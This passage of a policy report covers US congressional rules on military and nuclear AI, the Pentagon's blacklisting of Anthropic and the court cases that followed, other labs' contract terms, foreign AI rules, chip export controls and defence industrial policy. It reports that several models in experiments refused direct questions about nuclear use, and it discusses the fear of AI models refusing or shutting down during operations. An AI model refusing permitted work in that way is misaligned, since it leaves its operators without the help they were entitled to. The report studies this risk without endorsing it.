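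Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June that, according to Liang, would ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, which the committee's draft does not do. The oversight rules in the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) list AI for selecting nuclear targets, or for carrying out a launch, first among "high-consequence" applications. Before any of these could enter operational use, a very senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, documented how it might fail and prepared fallback procedures. Congress would normally receive notice 15 days before the first deployment, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

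The House draft gives the Pentagon more discretion. Basumallik and colleagues report that it would allow a year to update the policy on autonomous weapons, and that the new policy would have to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. But the House draft explicitly covers software that advises people. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the draft would apply to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including planning and the choice of targets and munitions.

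Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another's work, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its plan. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, also favours oversight but worries that the rules won't loosen quickly enough as the tools improve.

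For nuclear risk, the House's broader coverage may matter more than the Senate's ban. The ship incident and the experiments on automation bias suggest that AI is more likely to mislead decision-makers than to replace them. Ideally, Congress would combine the House's scope with the Senate's detail.

Both chambers also want the Pentagon to record AI failures. The Senate draft would create a central repository for malfunctions, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would set up a programme to report, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Such records might have shown whether the false report about the Chinese ship was part of a pattern. Testing could be harder to improve. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to confirm that systems work against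 an adapting enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Both committees' drafts promote military use of AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee urges the Pentagon in its draft to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and lists among its provisions a department-wide system for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed". The House draft would create a framework for the rapid deployment of AI models.

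The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 8 December the two chambers released competing texts. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) called its version "negotiated language", but Cole (2026) reported in *Competing defense bills emerge* that the chambers had failed to agree on a compromise. Neither version formally renames the Department of Defense the Department of War, the name the administration uses. As of 9 December the 2027 act was not law, so the ban on AI launch decisions was still a proposal.

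### The Anthropic dispute

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop AI for national security. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements around the same time. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already running on classified networks through a partnership with Palantir.

Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, says they covered "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The terms still allowed many other military uses, including intelligence analysis and planning.

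The conflict grew after Hegseth ordered on 9 January 2026 that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Washington Post reported that a hypothetical nuclear attack came up in the talks. A defence official told the paper that the Pentagon's technology chief had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile heading for the United States, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had replied that officials could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence uses. The conflicting accounts show that the Pentagon feared having to ask a supplier for permission when it had only minutes to act.

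Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new terms. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, and to force its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude endangered the military and the second that the military needed it.

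Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in Pentagon systems presented "a significant supply chain risk", and Anthropic received notice by email a day later. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

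Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth relied on two laws. One is a defence procurement law concerning the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company with no ties to a foreign enemy.

The two courts reached opposite conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco struck down the designation under the procurement law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she found the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop doing any business with the company.

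On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that letting its staff or contractors continue to build Claude into its information systems created a risk that the act covers. It also found the Pentagon's response to Anthropic's restrictions reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation.

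The rulings did not conflict because they concerned different orders. They let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own supply chain but not force contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Even so, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive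 in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing might not change the result. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

### What other laboratories accepted

On the same day that the government cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted their use for "all lawful purposes" but said it shared Anthropic's concerns and had addressed them in other ways. The contract language that OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A similar clause covers other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval, which would presumably include the use of nuclear weapons.

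OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It provides its models only through the cloud, which makes them harder to install on a drone or missile. It also keeps its own safety filters and has staff with security clearances monitor the work. In early March, after public criticism, it added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic wanted limits that applied regardless of what the law allowed, whereas OpenAI's clause on weapons applies only where existing rules require human control. Those rules include Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon is now supposed to rewrite. OpenAI said its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen its terms. If OpenAI is right, the contract could be stricter than the rewritten directive. But the Pentagon might read the clause differently, and the public has seen only excerpts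 of the contract.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, had agreed to the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline. The Information reported in April that Google had signed a classified agreement allowing "any lawful government purpose". Its terms reportedly state that Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But they also reportedly deny Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions, so the first statement may be little more than an expression of intent.

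By May the Pentagon had announced agreements for classified networks with several more companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. A limit set by one supplier therefore did little to stop the military from finding other models for the same uses. The limit might have worked better if all the leading laboratories had insisted on it together, though the Pentagon would have objected even more strongly.

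### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic authority. Military officers answer to an elected president and Congress, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If a company can decide which lawful operations its product may support, it has some power over national policy that the public can't easily take away. This matters more for AI than for most products because only a few companies make frontier models and the military may come to depend on them.

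However, a limit in a contract is different from a veto during an operation. The Pentagon knows about the limit before it signs and can buy from someone else if it rejects the terms. Suppliers often restrict how customers may use their software, and a company is normally free to refuse a sale. A restriction becomes a serious problem when the customer discovers it late or can't replace the product in time. Even under orders to move quickly, the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude.

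The appeals court gave particular weight to dependable supply. Its majority opinion describes the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The concern is reasonable, because several models in Touchent's experiments refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, and a refusal during a real attack could waste minutes needed to respond.

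But blacklisting a company may not solve this problem. Anthropic told the courts that it could not switch off or alter Claude once the model was running on the government's classified systems. That addresses the fear of deliberate sabotage, but not the risk of an unexpected refusal, which comes from the model's training. A model from a company that accepts all lawful uses can also refuse a request, because signing a contract does not change how the model behaves. Testing every supplier's models on the tasks they will perform would address this risk more directly.

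Anthropic's critics and supporters also disagree about what happens to a company that refuses the Pentagon's demands. The Pentagon could have let the agreement end and hired a competitor. Instead it used a power that Congress created to keep compromised equipment out of government systems. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warned the decision puts American firms at risk of punishment for such refusals. Some might respond by avoiding defence work, which would leave the military with fewer suppliers. The government says it acted on a security risk and not on Anthropic's opinions, a point on which Judge Lin and the appeals court disagreed.

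The case for supplier limits is strongest where the law has gaps, because "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can waive its own directive on them. On surveillance, Amodei pointed out that agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into profiles of people's lives on a scale that was impractical when analysts had to do it by hand. The Pentagon's statement that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance did not address Anthropic's concern about surveillance that is legal.

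The law has a similar gap for nuclear weapons. Unless Congress passes something like the Senate's ban, the only provision in law is the 2025 statement of policy. Without a ban, an all-lawful-uses contract would seem to let the military use a commercial model to help assess a missile warning or suggest nuclear targets, subject to the Pentagon's own policies and certification rules. A laboratory that wanted to keep its model out of this work would need to say so in its contract, and the two uses that Anthropic refused did not include such work.

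Contracts are a poor long-term answer to these gaps, because their terms are mostly secret and can change with a company's finances or leadership. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls on Congress to put the protections in the 2027 defence act. Legislation would answer the Pentagon's objection about unelected executives and apply equally to every supplier. But passing a law takes much longer than signing a contract, so in the meantime a supplier's terms may be the only limits beyond those the Pentagon imposes on itself.

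### The European Union, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive AI law in force, exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The main legal reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

The exemption depends on how people use a system. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies must comply with the act for the civilian version, but the armies' use remains exempt. If a police force later adopts software built for the military, the act applies to that new use. European armed forces may benefit indirectly from the testing and documentation that the act requires of commercial models. But the act would not prevent a member state from using such a model in a weapon or a nuclear command centre, so any restriction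 would have to come from national law, military policy or international law.

Britain relies mainly on policy that its Ministry of Defence writes for itself. The ministry adopted five ethical principles for military AI in 2022, including human responsibility and reliability. A 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turned them into requirements for staff and suppliers, and each part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for applying them. The government has said it doesn't intend to develop weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement. As in the United States, the ministry can revise these rules without a legislative vote.

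China's civilian AI rules mostly don't apply to the armed forces. The 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, not models that only soldiers use. The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which publishes little about its internal rules. A Chinese laboratory would find it much harder to refuse the state in public, because the National Intelligence Law requires companies to support intelligence work and the courts answer to the Communist Party. Outsiders can't tell whether Chinese firms privately negotiate limits on military use.

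## How do export controls treat a technology with both civilian and military uses?

An export control requires government permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. When an item has both civilian and military uses, officials ask how powerful it is, where it is going and who will use it. The United States has applied this approach to AI chips since October 2022. By late 2026 it was willing to consider sales to China of chips well above its own performance threshold, while it tried to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in other countries.

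### How a control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of dual-use items, each with a code and a technical description. The most powerful AI chips fall under code 3A090. An exporter first checks whether its product matches an entry, then whether that entry requires a licence for the destination. A chip that can be sold to a German company without a licence may need one if the buyer is in China or is a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany.

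Officials review many applications under a policy announced in advance. A "presumption of denial" means they will normally refuse, while case-by-case review means they weigh the details of each sale. Other controls depend on the end user or the end use. An exporter who knows that a product will go into a missile programme may need a licence even if the product is too ordinary to be on the control list.

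US export controls also cover some goods made abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can need a US licence if its production relied on American technology or equipment. This gives the US government much more control over the chip trade than domestic manufacturing alone would.

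### The first chip controls

The October 2022 controls covered advanced AI chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites military-civil fusion, a Chinese strategy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. If civilian firms share what they build with the military, a licensing officer cannot rule out military use just because a buyer runs a search engine. This helps explain why the rule restricted exports of powerful chips to all buyers in China, not just military ones.

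The first version of the US export controls on AI chips applied only to chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept most of the computing power. Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* reports that by late 2023 Chinese companies were training AI models on the H800 without significant problems.

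The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) replaced the connection test with simpler limits on processing performance. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule gave them too little time to prepare. The agency replied that a six-month delay would also have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with far less computing power.

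### The performance threshold, worked through

The main limit since 2023 is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, where

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is how many binary digits a chip uses for each number. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by the bit length stops a maker from changing the score just by quoting a different format. The agency follows the data sheet convention of counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

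NVIDIA lists the H100, one of the chips the rule keeps out of China, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains that the starred figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut for data containing many zeros, and that the ordinary rate is half as high. Multiplying the ordinary rate of 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives 15,832, more than three times the limit.

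The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware. Multiplying 296 by the bit length of 8 gives 2,368. The speed figure comes from the trade press because Nvidia doesn't seem to publish a data sheet for this chip. A buyer who asked for one on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, was told to contact the sales team.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
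|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 3.35 terabytes per second |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 4.8 terabytes per second |
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 4.0 terabytes per second |

The H20 was designed to fall just below the limits in the 2023 rule. Besides TPP, the rule tests performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that a maker can't avoid the limit by selling more and smaller chips. A data-centre chip can need a licence from a TPP of 2,400 if its density is at least 1.6, or from 1,600 if its density is at least 3.2. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9. It meets neither condition because its TPP is just below 2,400 and its density is just below 3.2.

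TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, which is shown in the last column of the table. Bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic when a chip is running a finished model, because the chip often spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory. The H20 reads memory faster than the H100, so it is fairly good for running a large model, though poor for training one. An army that wanted to use an existing model would mostly need chips that can run it well.

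### From the diffusion rule to H200 sales

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing of AI chip exports to most of the world. According to Tom's Hardware, the rule had three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies would have had unrestricted access. More than 100 other countries would each have been limited to roughly 50,000 H100-class chips over several years, though buyers there could import up to 1,700 a year without a licence. China and other arms-embargoed countries would have been shut out. The rule was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, but the second tier included friendly countries such as Poland and Israel.

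The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The administration was not loosening controls generally, since in April it had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which led Nvidia to write down $4.5 billion of inventory.

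After China eased some exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, Washington said it would license the H20 again. It then asked Nvidia and its rival AMD for 15 percent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers tied to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Jon Peddie, a chip analyst, told Tom's Hardware that the revenue share "pretty much shows the national security issue is a red herring". That slightly overstates the case, since a government can reasonably accept a small risk in return for something it wants. But a fee doesn't make a chip less useful to an army, and the deal showed Beijing that the controls were negotiable.

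The next change was much larger. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in effect since 15 January, moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second according to NVIDIA's *H200 GPU Datasheet* (2024). Counting sparsity would raise its TPP to 31,664, above the limit, which confirms that the lower figure is the right one. The TPP threshold of 4,800 still determines whether such a chip needs a licence, but exceeding it no longer means that officials will probably refuse.

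Under the January policy, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and they may not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, North Korea and five other places. The laboratory can confirm a chip's speed, but the military can still end up using a chip that meets the specification. That risk depends on the buyer's screening and on whether US officials can check that screening inside China.

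The government also takes 25 percent of H200 revenue, according to *Trump Lets Nvidia Sell H200 Chips to China for 25% Revenue Cut*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl. Morrison Foerster's account of the November 2026 chip rule lists no change to the January policy on direct sales.

### Smuggling

Export controls work only if they are enforced, and chips are easy to hide. According to Introl, the US Justice Department broke up a network for smuggling $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, some of them relabelled with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN". At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, a tiny fraction of Nvidia's sales but enough for a serious AI project.

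Larger diversions may go through companies that buy chips openly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion with Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of the Megaspeed investigation to find out whether officials mishandled it. The allegations remain unproven.

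To address this problem, the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule brings back part of the diffusion rule's logic for a much shorter list of countries.

### Renting chips in another country

A customer can rent a chip's computing power through a cloud service without the chip crossing a border. The November rule is mainly meant to restrict this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other arms-embargoed countries.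 Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, either at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. That is about 758 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.8 million chip-hours, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Hopper*. If an H800 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, then 757 of them, just under the limit, could do the same work in about five months instead of two. The limit would slow a project of that size but not prevent it. It would be a much bigger obstacle to the largest training runs, which use far more chips.

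A company might also rent from several unlinked data centres, or through a subsidiary that hides its ownership. The rule requires operators to investigate who owns their customers, but the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about past rentals "contestable", so companies may dispute in court whether earlier rentals were legal.

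### Model weights

Controls on chips do not stop anyone from copying a finished model. The diffusion rule was meant to address this with a new code, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It covered only closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. The November 2026 rule formally abolished the code, along with most of the diffusion rule.

Even if 4E091 had been in force, it would not have applied to published weights, which people abroad can download without any shipment for customs to inspect. A ban on publishing weights would have to apply before release, and it would bind only developers under American jurisdiction. DeepSeek and several other Chinese laboratories publish their weights, so foreign armed forces would still have access to capable models.

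Chip controls still affect what people can do with a downloaded model. Running thousands of copies, or training the model further on military data, takes a lot of compute. A small planning staff needs very little compute to summarise documents with a single copy, so export controls can hardly prevent that use.

### How nuclear suppliers and the Wassenaar Arrangement do it

The United States imposed its chip rules mostly on its own, although Japan and the Netherlands adopted related controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. Nuclear controls are older and have more countries behind them. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. It keeps two lists:

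- The **trigger list** covers nuclear material and items designed or prepared specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment centrifuges. An export triggers a requirement for safeguards, the inspections and accounting checks of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Members normally supply these items to a state without recognised nuclear weapons only if it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear activities.
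- The **dual-use list** covers items with ordinary industrial uses as well, such as precision machine tools and some strong alloys. Members added it in 1992, after inspectors found how much of this equipment Iraq had bought for its secret weapons programme.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates its members' export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods such as electronics, sensors and encryption software. Its 42 members include Russia but not China, which has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004.

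| Regime | Who decides | What it controls | How evasion comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, trigger list | Members agree the list by consensus; each issues its own licences | Nuclear material and specialised equipment | IAEA inspections, customs, intelligence |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, dual-use list | Same | Industrial goods useful for weapons | Shared refusals, customs, intelligence |
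| Wassenaar Arrangement | Members agree the lists by consensus; each issues its own licences | Conventional arms and dual-use technology | Shared refusals and transfer reports, national investigations |
| US chip rules | The United States | Chips above a performance threshold | Company checks, US investigations, informants |

Neither the Nuclear Suppliers Group nor the Wassenaar Arrangement is a treaty organisation, and neither can punish a member. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has the firmer rule against undercutting. If one member refuses to sell a dual-use item, the others are supposed to consult it before approving a similar sale. Wassenaar members report some refusals to one another but remain free to make the sale. Both groups need consensus to change their control lists, so a single government can block an update. This has been a serious problem at Wassenaar since Russia invaded Ukraine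 in 2022, and is one reason the United States and its allies now coordinate new technology controls outside it.

Export control lists alone have not stopped determined buyers. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan ran a network that bought centrifuge parts from workshops in several countries, often with false statements about their use. In 2003, American and British intelligence led to the seizure of one of the network's shipments to Libya aboard the *BBC China*. The case resembles chip smuggling more than the theft of bomb material because the parts were industrial goods with plausible civilian uses.

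Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, is easier to single out. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, and inspectors can measure its composition. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly what a state needs for a first bomb, so inspectors know how much missing material should worry them. Producing fissile material requires unusual facilities that leave traces in dust samples. Enriched uranium is harder to detect at a border because it gives off little radiation and a smuggler can shield it. The system works mainly because inspectors measure the material where states produce and store it.

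No comparable physical test distinguishes a military AI chip from a civilian one, since the same H100 can do both jobs. Chips also have no equivalent of the 25-kilogram figure, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. But very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so governments can control production more easily than they can track millions of finished chips. Some researchers want chips to report their own location, which might also help verify a future treaty, but Chinese officials already suspect American chips of containing tracking features.

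### China's own controls

China also uses export controls, and it has the stronger position in raw materials. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, China has required exporters to get a licence for each sale of any of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets used in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

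In October 2025 Beijing added five more elements to its rare earth export controls and extended the controls to foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, its version of the foreign direct product rule. After trade talks with Washington it suspended the October measures for a year, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the suspension also covers industrial diamonds and some lithium battery technology. The April controls on seven elements remain in force.

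China has suspended its 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, dual-use metals important for chips and military equipment. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China never suspended the part of the 2024 order that bans exports of dual-use items to US military users. American missile makers therefore cannot count on Chinese materials, even while civilian firms can buy them.

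China's controls separate military from civilian customers more clearly on paper than the American chip rules do, but China faces the same difficulty in practice, since a magnet factory may sell to both a carmaker and an arms company. The short suspensions suggest that Beijing, like Washington, also values its controls as leverage in negotiations.

China has also restricted purchases of American chips. In 2025 its internet regulator told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to pause purchases of Nvidia's H20 chips while it investigated possible tracking features and backdoors. Nvidia denied that the chips had either. The pause also suited China's effort to build its own chip industry.

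### Have the US controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese demand for weakened chips is some of the best evidence that the controls have had an effect. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese firms had ordered around 700,000 H20s by the summer of 2025, even though the H100 offers 6.7 times the H20's processing performance. They would be unlikely to order so many if they could easily buy better chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

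The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell more than a million H20s in China, compared with the 550,000 Ascend 910B chips that Chinese companies planned to buy from Huawei, according to TechPowerUp. The Huawei chips would still have supplied slightly more raw computing power in total, because each 910B has a TPP of over 5,000, so the number of chips sold is not a clear measure of dependence on Nvidia. Buyers seem to have wanted the H20 for its faster memory and for CUDA, which the threshold did not restrict and Huawei could not easily match.

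Aaron Ginn argued in an op-ed that the ban on H20 sales from April to July 2025 failed to slow China's AI development. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia amplifies op-ed claiming H20 export ban failed to slow China's AI* summarises his evidence, which includes a grey market in more powerful chips and advances by DeepSeek and Z.AI. Three months is too short a test, since companies could keep using the chips they already had. The grey market shows that enforcement was weak, but smuggled chips also cost more and come without normal support. Nvidia, which promoted the article, had billions of dollars in sales at stake.

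DeepSeek's V3 is a stronger example for the sceptics. It outperformed Meta's Llama 3 with 2.8 million chip-hours of training, against Llama 3's 30.8 million. Better methods can evidently make up for a large shortage of hardware. But the H800s it used were legal exports until the 2023 rule, so V3 is better evidence about the gap in the 2022 controls than about the later controls. The 2.8 million figure also excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments. SemiAnalysis believes the company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. US authorities have looked into whether intermediaries in Singapore supplied some of them.

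This evidence suggests that the controls have made large-scale commercial AI slower and more expensive in China, though nobody can say by how much. They have also given Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, which could weaken the controls over time. Estimating the net effect would require knowing how fast both industries would have grown without the controls.

There is much less evidence about the Chinese military, although it was the main reason for the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia seeks extra 300,000 H20 GPUs to meet China's surging AI demand* notes that critics of H20 sales fear the chip's speed at running models could help China's military AI. Nvidia replies that the H20 is "not a military product" and that China has enough domestic chips for government work. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because many military tasks need only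 hundreds or thousands of chips. An army can take domestically made chips before other buyers and get the rest through smugglers. The controls therefore probably affect the Chinese military mainly by delaying commercial models that it might later adopt, and published model weights shorten that delay.

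## How does industrial policy tie commercial AI to defence and nuclear programmes?

Governments use industrial policy to build up industries they consider important, and several now count chips and AI among them. The US government, which restricts exports of AI chips, also owns shares in a chipmaker, pays for AI research at its nuclear weapons laboratories and is buying a missile defence system that will depend heavily on software. The money comes with some conditions, mostly about what companies build and where, and very few about the safety of AI.

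### From chip subsidies to shareholdings

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for making chips in the United States. A major reason was dependence on Taiwan, which makes over 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. Intel was an obvious candidate for support because, according to CSIS, it is the only US-based company that can make such chips.

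In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's subsidies into a shareholding. Under the terms Intel announced, the government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the company. It funded the purchase with $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion already awarded under Secure Enclave, a programme that makes chips for the Pentagon.

According to documents from a shareholder lawsuit, reported in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer said the board could refuse the deal, but that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. Earlier that month, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign over his ties to China. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive,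 but the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge was due to hear the case on 10 December.

Intel is the largest investment in the US government's growing portfolio. A Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) tracker lists 30 deals worth $26.7 billion since January 2025. Many have little direct connection to AI. When there were only 16 deals, CFR found that nine were in critical minerals, a response to China's restrictions on rare earths. More recent deals are closer to AI. Stoll's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* names seven firms in the AI supply chain, including the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, that have signed letters of intent. Those deals could still change or fall through.

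The legal basis for these investments is uneven. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that only one of the agencies involved, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear authority from Congress to own shares, and Congress intended it for development projects abroad. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts the deals with President Truman's 1952 seizure of steel mills, which the Supreme Court found unlawful. Truman acted against the owners' wishes, whereas today's companies have formally consented. Lawfare notes that some may have done so under duress, which the Intel documents make plausible.

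### Orders, priority powers and federal land

A government can also build an industry by promising to buy what it makes. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme of about $1 billion that aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It delivered hundreds by the deadline. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced a loose successor, the Drone Dominance Program, which spreads about $1 billion over four rounds of orders for small attack drones. The plan was to buy 30,000 at about $5,000 each in the first round and 150,000 at about $2,300 each in the last.

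Those figures make the first round worth $150 million and the last $345 million, which gives companies a reason to build factories before they win the later contracts. The drones use motors, cameras and chips from the civilian market. Many rely on a human pilot, but software that recognises objects can keep a drone on course after jamming cuts the pilot's link. The Pentagon is also accepting fewer suppliers, down from 12 to 5, in return for lower prices.

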